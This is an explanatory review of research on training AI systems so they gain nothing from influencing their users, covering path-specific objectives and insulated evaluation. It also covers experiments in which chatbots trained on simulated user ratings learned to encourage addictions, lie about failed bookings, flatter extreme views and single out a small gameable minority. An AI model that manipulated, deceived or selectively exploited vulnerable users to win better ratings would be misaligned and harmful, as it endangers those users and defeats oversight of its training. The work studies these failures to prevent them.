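# Experiments on influence-blind training in language models and recommender systems

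## What is influence-blind training, and how could it be tested?

Influence-blind training is training in which an AI system's score does not depend on its effect on the person who evaluates or uses it. The phrase is a descriptive label for several methods that researchers developed separately and under different names, mostly for language models that learn from people's ratings and recommender systems that learn from people's clicks. The methods are all meant to address the concern that a system can get better feedback, and so a higher score, by changing people or what they believe instead of serving them better.

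In machine learning, a *reward* is a number that scores what a system has done, and a *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust the policy over many trials so that it collects more reward. The designers choose the reward but do not specify how the system should earn it.

For language models, the standard version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A recommender system picks the posts, videos or articles that a person sees next. Its reward is usually a measure of engagement, such as clicks. Each click reflects the person's state at that moment, including any effects of what the system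 has already shown them.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They regard changing the users as a form of cheating in cases such as news recommendation, because the designers cared how the system became accurate but specified only accuracy as the goal. They do not think such influence is always bad. For example, a collision warning system makes its own predictions false whenever it works, and people do not object to that influence.

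*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example. Bob dislikes conspiracy content and rates it at minus 100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates the same content at plus 100. If the system's reward is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, then over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him and keep showing him the content, because the later ratings outweigh the first. Bob's ratings are sincere throughout, so collecting them more carefully would not help.

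RLHF has a version of the same problem, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, in whatever state of mind the answer has produced. Carroll and colleagues note that flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of an awkward fact can then raise the rating without improving the answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describing RLHF as explicitly rewarding outputs for their downstream effects on evaluators' preferences. Both arguments concern what the training rewards, and whether a given model learns to influence raters in this way has to be tested.

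### Delicate state and the control incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from cases where nobody can write down the obvious remedy, a reward that encourages good influence and penalizes bad, because that would require listing the preferences a user ought to have. They use the term *delicate state* for a part of the world, such as a user's preferences, that is both subtle and manipulable.

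A state is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, as with political views, or there may be one that the designers cannot be trusted to describe. The law may forbid rewarding a system for changing the state, as with the market price of an asset. Sometimes the state is the physical mechanism that computes the reward, and a system that altered it would escape the punishment for doing so. The designers may also want a division of roles, much as a judge applies the law and leaves the political consequences to others.

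A state is manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily do harm, and stable if it comes to little harm when nobody is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both to a puzzle box, which opens at once under the right pressure in the right spots but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They also borrow the distinction in computer security between protecting against accidents and protecting against attackers. For example, making a programmer type a repository's name before deleting it guards against accidental deletion but wouldn't stop an attacker. Removing a system's incentive to influence people protects against deliberate manipulation but not against accidental harm.

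Any claim that influence-blind training is safe therefore assumes stability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs are fairly stable, since most people manage to think for themselves under pressure from many sides, but they don't test this hypothesis. They concede that one bad example can refute stability, while proving it looks very hard.

The usual tool for defining an incentive to influence something is the causal influence diagram, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) developed for this purpose. One kind of node represents the system's decision, another represents the reward, and the remaining nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow between two nodes means that the first causally affects the second. In the diagram for a recommender, one arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's clicks, which are the reward. A second route runs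 from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and from those opinions to the clicks.

A system has a *control incentive* (in full, an instrumental control incentive) on a variable if it can gain reward by changing that variable. Formally, there is a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, changing the decision's effect on X while holding its other effects fixed can change the expected reward. For a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to the reward through X. When there is such a path, at least some systems that fit the diagram have the incentive.

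In the recommender's diagram, the user's opinions lie on such a path. Everitt and colleagues propose to remove it by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual clicks, with the predictions made by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts still affect the predicted clicks, so the system still has an incentive to pick posts the user likes, but a change in the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. The model has to predict what the *original* user would click, so training it on data from people whose opinions had already been changed by earlier posts would reintroduce the influence. As one way to avoid this, they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

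The test has limits that also apply to any method built on it. A diagram shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and drawing it requires knowing the causal structure. The test can also miss side effects. A system might change people's opinions under every optimal policy and still have no control incentive on them, as long as the opinions do not affect the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes control incentives from intentions. An intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive depends on whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable. The claim that an incentive has been removed is therefore about the training objective, and does not establish how the trained network will behave.

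### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues turn the graphical test into a recipe. A *path-specific objective* (PSO) counts only those effects of an action on reward that do not pass through the delicate state. Write Z for the delicate state over time, U for the total reward, a for the action under evaluation, π for the policy that the system will follow afterwards, and ā for some default action. Write Z(ā) for the course that Z would have taken had the system chosen ā. Then, up to a constant that makes no difference to the choice of action,

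PSO(a) = E[ U | action a now, policy π afterwards, Z set to Z(ā) ]

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same formula with Z(a) in place of Z(ā), so it includes the action's real effect on the delicate state. In a simulator, the influence-blind calculation takes two passes. The first runs the world forward under the default action and records the values of Z. The second runs it forward under a, overwrites Z at each step with the recorded values, and adds up the reward. The overwriting also blocks indirect effects, where the action changes another part of the world that would then have changed Z.

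The second pass describes a world that never occurs, in which a user has read the article but has the tastes of someone who has not. Experiments therefore cannot measure a path-specific effect that extends over more than one step. Estimating one requires a simulator or additional assumptions about how the person would have responded. The designers must also be able to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard for something like a belief. And they must decide which parts of the world count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as an ethical decision.

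The assumed course of Z is the *baseline*. They describe three ways to choose it and consider the first, a policy baseline, the most principled. Here the designers choose a default policy they trust and simulate how Z would develop under it, which requires a good simulation of the whole system. For a recommender, the default policy could be to pick articles at random. A state baseline instead uses a rule for how Z tends to develop by itself, for instance that people's tastes slowly sharpen. A fixed-state baseline holds Z at a recorded value, which is reasonable if one expects little change anyway.

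Whichever they choose, the baseline must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly. Suppose the designers estimated a user's "natural" tastes from a questionnaire filled in after the user saw the recommendations. The recommendations would affect the answers, which would set the baseline used in the reward, so there would again be a directed path from action to reward through the user's tastes. In the extreme case, where the baseline is the value Z actually took, the formula becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. A second, more technical requirement is that the substituted values should not depend on the policy currently in training, because otherwise the standard proofs that the learning algorithm converges do not apply.

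Carroll and colleagues doubt that any of these baselines correctly settles whose preferences should count. Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy would be to keep him one, and to bring him back if he ever drifted away. Scoring by the preferences that a person would have developed without the system avoids some of this, but gives up any improvement the system might have helped with. Either choice can still allow harmful influence. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet although it would not make him happy. A system that scores by that longing will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, rating each further step at minus 10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his new preferences don't enter the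 score. This seems a fair objection to the choice of baseline, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the system gains nothing from changing Derek's preferences as such.

### A worked example: barging

In the smallest demonstration of a path-specific objective (PSO) in Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route always works, but the ice cream is half gone by the time the agent arrives, so the reward is 1 and the episode ends. The short route would give a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it, and trying to take it does nothing while they are there. The agent can also push the person into the river, which gives a reward of 0 and clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state.

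An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. If the designers had penalised barging by 11, this behaviour would get minus 1, and the agent would do better to take the long way for a reward of 1. The penalty is easy to write in this toy world, but the PSO is meant for cases where it isn't, so the agent trains without the penalty.

A fixed-state baseline holds the person's position at its current value, so while the person is on the path, the PSO evaluates every plan as if they will stay there. Barging and then taking the short way is worth 0, because the path is still blocked in the calculation. The long way is worth 1, so the agent takes it.

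| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward if barging costs 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| PSO | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| PSO with 10% random actions | Takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the agent takes a random action one time in ten and sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. The baseline at the next step is then the person's new position, and the short way is open, so the agent takes it. These accidents explain why its average reward rises above 1 and why it occasionally incurs the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues argue that in many cases people would want this behaviour, because the agent responds to changes in the delicate state but never causes them as a means to an end. An agent that always avoided the short way would score lower even on the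 penalised measure.

The example doesn't show whether a large trained model would behave like this. It is a table with two states and three actions, so one can work out the optimal policy by hand, and the person can get hurt only if somebody barges. The state is stable by construction. Farquhar and colleagues also tried the PSO in a simulated recommender whose users' preferences are not stable, with less clear-cut results.

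### Keeping the answer away from the evaluator

The PSO with a policy baseline is a form of *counterfactual evaluation*, which scores an action by the beliefs or preferences a person would have had without that action. *Insulated evaluation*, an older idea, needs no model of the person. It takes the score from an evaluator whose state the learner's output cannot change.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a question-answering system on this principle. Most of the time, people read its answer and the system gets a reward of 0 whatever it said. With some small probability, nobody reads the answer, and an automated judge waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy. Because the system is rewarded only for answers that nobody has read, a manipulative answer gets no more reward than any other wrong answer. This holds as long as the system cannot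 affect the judge and the question can be settled automatically.

A small experiment also tested how influence-blind training affects accuracy. A simple neural network had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. When the prediction was public, investors reacted, and the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 without a public forecast therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on public ones, because it had learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody saw the prediction.

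By the same arithmetic, a public forecast of 10.5 for that company would have been exactly right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. A network rewarded on its public forecasts could have reached perfect accuracy by announcing inflated profits that came true because they were announced. Insulating the network removed the reward for finding that solution, but it also made the forecast wrong whenever anyone used it.

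In recent theoretical work, Bengio and colleagues propose a related method, "consequence-invariant" training, for a pure predictor. The training objective and every update depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and the predictor's answers in use never feed back into its training. They prove that, under their assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. However, they specify part of the design only as a list of requirements and do not report a trained system.

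### Four approaches that are easy to confuse

Removing a system's incentive to influence people is different from penalising influence. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner with no incentive to change someone's preferences is not the same as one with an incentive to preserve them. If the reward falls whenever the user changes, the system has an incentive to prevent change, even when the user has met a good argument. *Impact regularisers* penalise a system for moving the world away from what would have happened had it done nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes how this can lead a system to finish its task, collect the reward and then undo the result to return the world to that baseline. Measuring the deviation afresh from each previous state prevents this particular behaviour. Carroll and colleagues examined a strict constraint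 that forbids any departure from the natural course of a person's preferences, and found that in most of their examples it allowed the system only to do nothing.

Filtering catches bad outputs after the system has produced them but doesn't change the reward, so the incentive remains and any influence the filter misses is still rewarded. A drop in harmful outputs after filtering is therefore no evidence that the incentive has gone. Filtering and influence-blind training can be combined. The design of Bengio and colleagues includes both a guardrail and consequence-invariant training. *AI Safety* (2026), which takes up that design, puts a check in the deployment layer that compares predicted consequences with preset safety thresholds before it permits an action.

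Making the learner short-sighted is the closest alternative to influence-blind training, and people often treat the two as the same. Influence tends to lower the score now and raise it later, as with Bob, so a system that optimises only the next step will pass up much of it, but not all. Clickbait raises the score immediately, and a longer horizon would be needed to count the user's later loss of trust. The same holds for a single flattering answer to a single rater. A short horizon also excludes every later effect, whereas a PSO excludes only those that run through the delicate state and would still let a recommender earn its users' loyalty through good service.

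Making an agent short-sighted is also harder than it sounds. Krueger and colleagues built a test in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point in the next round, so an agent that maximizes only the current round's reward should always defect. They set a standard algorithm, Q-learning, to ignore all future reward, but in three of five runs it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so cooperation coincided with high-scoring rounds in its data, and it learned to associate cooperating with high immediate reward. The long-term incentive also returned when an outer training loop replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, even though each learner was short-sighted on its own.

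### What a direct test needs

The basic design is to train the same learner twice, with and without the insulation, keeping the model, the users and the amount of training the same. Comparing two different models, or one model before and after general safety training, leaves too many other explanations open. A good experiment may need more than two arms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) studies a different method, which tells a language model during training how suggestible its evaluator is. It compares the resulting model with one that saw no such labels and one that saw shuffled labels, which tests whether the mere presence of a label explains any improvement. An equivalent control for influence-blind training would keep all the additional machinery (the second simulation and the substituted state) and break only the insulation.

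The uninsulated learner has to misbehave, because otherwise the insulation has no misbehaviour to remove. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise the score, *revealed* if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner does pick it up. If neither learner manipulates anyone, the insulation may have worked, or the learner may have been too weak to discover manipulation. Krueger and colleagues kept their tests extremely simple partly for this reason.

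The experimenter then needs a measure of influence that is separate from the training reward, because a high reward could mean either that the system served users well or that it changed them. Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if the person's preferences develop differently under it than they would if the system did nothing. An experimenter can run both cases in a simulation. Krueger and colleagues used a simpler measure in their recommender. They tracked how far users' interests had moved from where they began, separately from the accuracy of the recommendations.

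Influence in this sense can remain after the control incentive is gone, since Derek's preferences still change. A test should therefore include a system that learns nothing, such as one that acts at random, to show how much change happens anyway. It should also treat remaining influence in the insulated learner as a separate finding from a remaining incentive.

Influence on real people is harder to measure, and a single number will probably not be enough. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. It measures *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative techniques, separately from *efficacy*, whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. The setting also matters. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026)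 ran six leading language models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments and ranked the models by how often they manipulated. The rankings were almost uncorrelated across environments, with an average rank correlation of 0.055, so a method that makes a model less manipulative in one simulated task might have no effect in another.

The experimenter also has to measure how much less useful the insulation makes the system, and the training reward is again the wrong measure. In the barging example, reward falls from 10 to 1 because the method is working as intended. The relevant measure is the benefit people actually received, their *true utility*, which a simulation can record without showing it to the learner. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the error on public forecasts provided such a measure. Without one, a system that does nothing would score best, because it would influence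 people least.

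## Do language models trained on user feedback learn to manipulate users?

The fullest evidence that ordinary training on feedback teaches language models to manipulate users comes from an experiment with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took chatbots that had already been through safety training and trained them further to earn good ratings. Some or all of the simulated users were *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The chatbots learned to encourage addictions, lie about failed bookings and agree with extreme political views. When only 2% of users were gameable, a chatbot learned to recognise them and misbehave only with them. Williams and colleagues did not train an influence-blind version for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether influence-blind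 training would prevent this behaviour.

AI companies have good commercial reasons to train on feedback from users instead of paid annotators, since it is free and lets them tailor a chatbot to each person. But a user's messages contain information about the person who will rate the response, whereas a model usually has no information about its annotators. The model can therefore learn to manipulate different kinds of users in different ways.

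### Iterated KTO

Users of a deployed chatbot rarely compare pairs of answers, as standard RLHF requires, but some of them press thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a training method for such unpaired labels. It makes a model more likely to produce the answers marked good and less likely to produce the answers marked bad. Williams and colleagues ran it in a loop:

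1. The current model holds 160 conversations, each from a different starting prompt.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the simulated user assigns to each. A conversation with several turns gets the average of its scores.
3. The ten conversations with the highest scores count as thumbs up, and the ten with the lowest count as thumbs down. The other 140 play no part in the update.
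4. One pass of KTO over those twenty conversations produces a new model, and the loop starts again with that model.

The researchers used the ranking in step 3 in place of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because the simulated users were very bad at following an instruction to give feedback only occasionally. They continued training until the ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the highest-rated version, which a company would probably choose.

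New behaviour arises only from randomness in the model's own replies, because nothing in the training loop supplies a manipulative answer or asks for one. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, behaved well in almost every conversation, and the best-rated behaviour often conflicted with its safety training. Training might well never have produced manipulation, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. An earlier version of the experiment, which trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations and ignored the worst, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably. Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that imperfect feedback is the cause and that other training methods would have the same problem.

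### Four kinds of conversation

The experiment used four environments, divided into 28 sub-environments, with about 128,000 starting prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and there were enough that the model never saw the same one twice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, except in the action advice environment, where the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because they found Llama too unrealistic.

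| Environment | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12, each with two types of user | 76,800 | 1 | Encouraging harmful habits |
| Booking assistance | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | Lying about failed bookings, or steering users away from booking |
| Action advice | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | Nudging users towards harmful acts |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | Agreeing with users' views, however extreme |

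In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence and hopes to hear that it is fine to carry on. The instructions to the simulated rater make this preference explicit. In the overspending conversations, for example, a gameable user wants the chatbot to approve of the overspending. During training, the model stopped mentioning the consequences and began to encourage the habit. It told one pharmacist with a lottery addiction that taking medicine from work to sell was more like a temporary loan, and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

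In booking assistance, the user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user cannot see, and the rating tends to fall if the model mentions it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on whether the user should make the trip at all, or to ignore the error and ask for more details. According to the model's standing instructions, users would not know about an error unless the model mentioned one. This made the deception easier for the model to discover than it might be elsewhere. But the same instructions forbade the model to give any ticket details that had not come from a successful booking call, so it broke an explicit rule when it invented them.

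In action advice, users are unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking or gambling. After the chatbot replies, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation draws the user's decision from that estimate. Users who go ahead report that they enjoyed it, which can raise their later ratings. The trained model left out the risks and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. In this setting the model can get higher ratings by changing what users do, whereas in therapy talk users' wishes are already fixed and the model only has to please them.

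Users reveal a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right outlook in how they ask political questions, and the simulated raters prefer answers that match that outlook. The model already agreed with users a good deal before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly even with the most extreme views.

The learned behaviour also carried over easily to sub-environments that the researchers had held back from training, and sometimes to other environments. For example, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

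### Targeting a small minority

In the first experiments, every user was gameable. This is reasonable for booking assistance, where no user can see the hidden error, but much less plausible for therapy talk, where many real people would rate a chatbot higher for telling them a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with others who wanted the chatbot to talk them out of the habit. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

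Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell. The researchers compare the result to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Attackers usually create backdoors, but here ordinary training on ratings produced one.

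An example with invented numbers shows why this policy earns the most reward. Suppose that gameable users rate an encouraging reply 9 and a discouraging one 2, and that other users do the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that encourages everyone averages 2.14, a model that discourages everyone averages 8.86, and a model that tells the two groups apart gets 9 every time. Treating gameable users differently earns more reward however rare they are.

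The gain in this example is only 0.14 points. KTO's selection step probably explains why such a small gain was enough to shape the model's behaviour. Among 160 conversations, about three will be with gameable users. As long as the model gives those users good advice, their low ratings will tend to put these conversations among the bottom ten, and the update will push the model away from those replies. Williams and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it follows from how the algorithm selects its examples.

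One comparison tested whether the background notes caused the difference in treatment. A model trained with 10% gameable users responded to two copies of the same man that differed only in the notes. He was a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who asked whether a small amount would get him through the week. The model urged him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as willing to look at what his addiction was doing to his family.

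One might object that a word like "gullible" all but tells the model whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with equal numbers of gameable and other users, and changed how the model could tell them apart:

- **Favourite colour.** The notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it did so faster than in the original experiment.
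- **Clear messages.** There were no notes, but the first message made the type of user fairly obvious. The model again learned faster than before.
- **Ambiguous messages.** There were no notes, and the first message revealed little. The model had trouble telling users apart in one turn but none in two.
- **Identical messages.** Both types of user opened with the same words, so the model could learn the difference only from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

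So targeting did not depend on describing users as gullible. The description may even have slowed the learning, because a safety-trained model may be more careful with someone it has been told is vulnerable. The 20% figure also shows that targeting can go wrong and harm people who would have preferred good advice.

These checks do not show that the model could identify a 2% minority from faint cues. With the invented ratings above, encouraging a user raises the expected rating only if that user is more likely than not to be gameable. A faint cue is enough to meet that condition in an evenly mixed population, but the cue has to be strong if only one user in fifty is gameable. Williams and colleagues expect the 75% and 20% rates to change with the make-up of the population.

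### Larger models and longer conversations

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour increased significantly, so the effect is not limited to one Llama model. They treat these results as a lower bound because they tuned the training settings less carefully for the Gemma-2 models.

The researchers had less success with longer conversations, where manipulation of the kind in Bob's example should earn the most reward. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with runs of one or two turns. They attribute this to the training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but their experiment only demonstrates manipulation that is rewarded almost immediately. It provides no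 evidence that a language model will learn to change a user gradually for a later reward.

The most direct follow-up suggests that the answer is less simple for larger models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three environments (therapy talk, action advice and political questions) so that half the users in each were gameable. They trained 11 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three times each in every environment. Their main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than other users, as scored by a separate language model.

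In therapy talk, larger models tended to exploit gameable users less. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model exploited users less than every smaller one. In the other two environments, larger models tended to exploit these users more, with correlations of +0.81 for action advice and +0.72 for political questions.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users had a small, unreliable effect. The correlation came close to its value in therapy talk only after the researchers also removed differences in writing style, so that gameable users no longer sounded as if they were looking for approval. Larger models seem more cautious when the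 danger is explicit but better at exploiting users when it is only implied. This fits Williams and colleagues' finding that a favourite colour worked faster than the word "gullible".

In therapy conversations, the protection came from safety training rather than model size itself. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. The models at risk also couldn't be identified from their initial behaviour. The Qwen chatbots with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all initially treated gameable and other users alike, but the 4-billion one ended up exploiting gameable users more than the two smaller Qwen models did.

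The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generated five replies to each prompt and learned from the differences in their rewards. If none of the five is harmful, GRPO has no harmful behaviour to reinforce. KTO selects extremes from 160 conversations, so a single unusual reply can enter the training data. This could explain why Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour in a model with 27 billion parameters, while the larger chatbots in the later experiment mostly did not become harmful in therapy conversations. But Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO, so they have not compared the two methods on the same models.

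### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for a similar effect when a model writes for an audience instead of a single user. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who read two versions of each text and chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the models to imitate the version the majority chose, and the other also taught them to predict the reasons the audience gave.

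GPT-4o then checked the texts against the original material for problems. The table gives the percentage of texts with each problem before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
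| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The models' behaviour got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, although they had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention, and one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can sound more dramatic than the underlying rates. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. With the simpler training method, its sales misrepresentation rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches to 15 out of 1,024.

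The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies. On average, populism rose again by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. The evidence is therefore stronger for exaggeration and populist rhetoric than for false news.

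This is a weaker form of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found, because the models wrote one text for everybody and could not single out vulnerable people. The audience also saw only the competing texts, not the source material, so a false claim was penalised only if it looked implausible. Real readers can sometimes check claims, which El and Zou acknowledge might reduce the effect.

A recent experiment suggests another explanation that such studies need to rule out. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) concludes that misalignment can emerge in a model continually updated on feedback from simulated users who want nothing harmful. These users praise the model's answers in general terms or express harmless preferences about style, and they accept refusals without complaint. If this is right, a chatbot that behaves worse after many rounds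 of training has not necessarily learned that influencing users brings better feedback. The mixed population in therapy talk is better evidence of such learning than a before-and-after comparison, because the same model, after the same training, misbehaved mainly with the users who rewarded it.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

The main objection to the experiment of Williams and colleagues is that they designed the simulated users to be vulnerable to manipulation. They instructed gameable users to like encouragement, made the booking tool fail every time, and had harmful acts turn out to be enjoyable. Training to maximise ratings then led the model to exploit these weaknesses.

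Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. They argue from the 2% result that only a few real users need to behave like the simulated ones. They also give reasons to expect some bad feedback from real people, who may enjoy validation, give a rating before the consequences are clear, or be unable to see what the chatbot did. Some may reward harmful answers on purpose. Repeatedly deploying such a chatbot to real users would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so they point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

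This seems a good reply to the charge that the result is irrelevant, but it doesn't settle how often the conditions hold in practice. A real chatbot would need to have users who reward harmful answers and some reliable sign of who those users are, both of which the simulation supplied.

Research on simulated users gives more specific reasons for caution. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real people's conversations with models to simulated versions. It found that the real people were less sycophantic than the models, whereas the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models and became increasingly so as the conversation went on. *HumanLM* (2026) argues that most simulators imitate surface features of people's writing but miss the beliefs and emotions behind it. Both problems probably matter most in long conversations and less in therapy talk, where the simulator only had to rate a single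 reply and its instructions specified what the user wanted.

A model can also exploit quirks of one simulated user in ways that would not work on others. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies hardly varied earned higher rewards than one trained with a more varied user, but did worse on a separate test. Some of the reward in the manipulation experiments could also come from pleasing one particular language model. Eshuijs and colleagues found that their simulated rater's estimates of user satisfaction agreed poorly with those of a second language model. Their measure of harm was more reliable. Three people rated 150 of the replies without seeing the scores from the model that judged harm, and its scores matched their ratings almost as well as their ratings matched one another. The harmful replies were therefore harmful by human standards, but it is less certain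 that real users would have rewarded them.

Feedback from real users can reward behaviour that nobody intended. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions, which users had often given to affectionate goodbyes. The share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% under the strongest setting, and the chatbot sometimes repeated the word over and over. This fault is much milder than encouraging an addiction, but it arose in the same way, from a signal that only partly reflected what users wanted.

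## Do safety data, outside judges and standard evaluations catch the manipulation?

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to stop their chatbots from learning to manipulate users. One added safety data to the training, and the other used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The safety data barely reduced the harm. Filtering often helped, but in booking assistance it led the chatbot to steer users in subtler ways instead of lying. Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly failed to distinguish the manipulative chatbots from the original one.

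Both remedies keep the user's rating as the reward, so neither is a form of influence-blind training. Their results are still useful for comparison because both are familiar and easy to apply, and an influence-blind method would have to do better to justify its added complexity. It might not do better in therapy talk, where the chatbot can please gameable users without changing what they want.

### Mixing in safety data

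The first remedy added examples of good behaviour to every round of training. The researchers tried two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety. To fit KTO, they split each pair and labelled the preferred answer a thumbs up and the other a thumbs down. They hoped the added data would stop the model from ever trying the most harmful replies. But even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, and PKU-SafeRLHF did not help much more than HH-RLHF.

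One likely reason is that the two sets of examples do not conflict. A general safety dataset contains little that resembles a therapy app with notes about a patient who wants approval, so a model can handle the safety examples well and still encourage the gambler. Williams and colleagues did not test this explanation, but later work on a related problem supports it.

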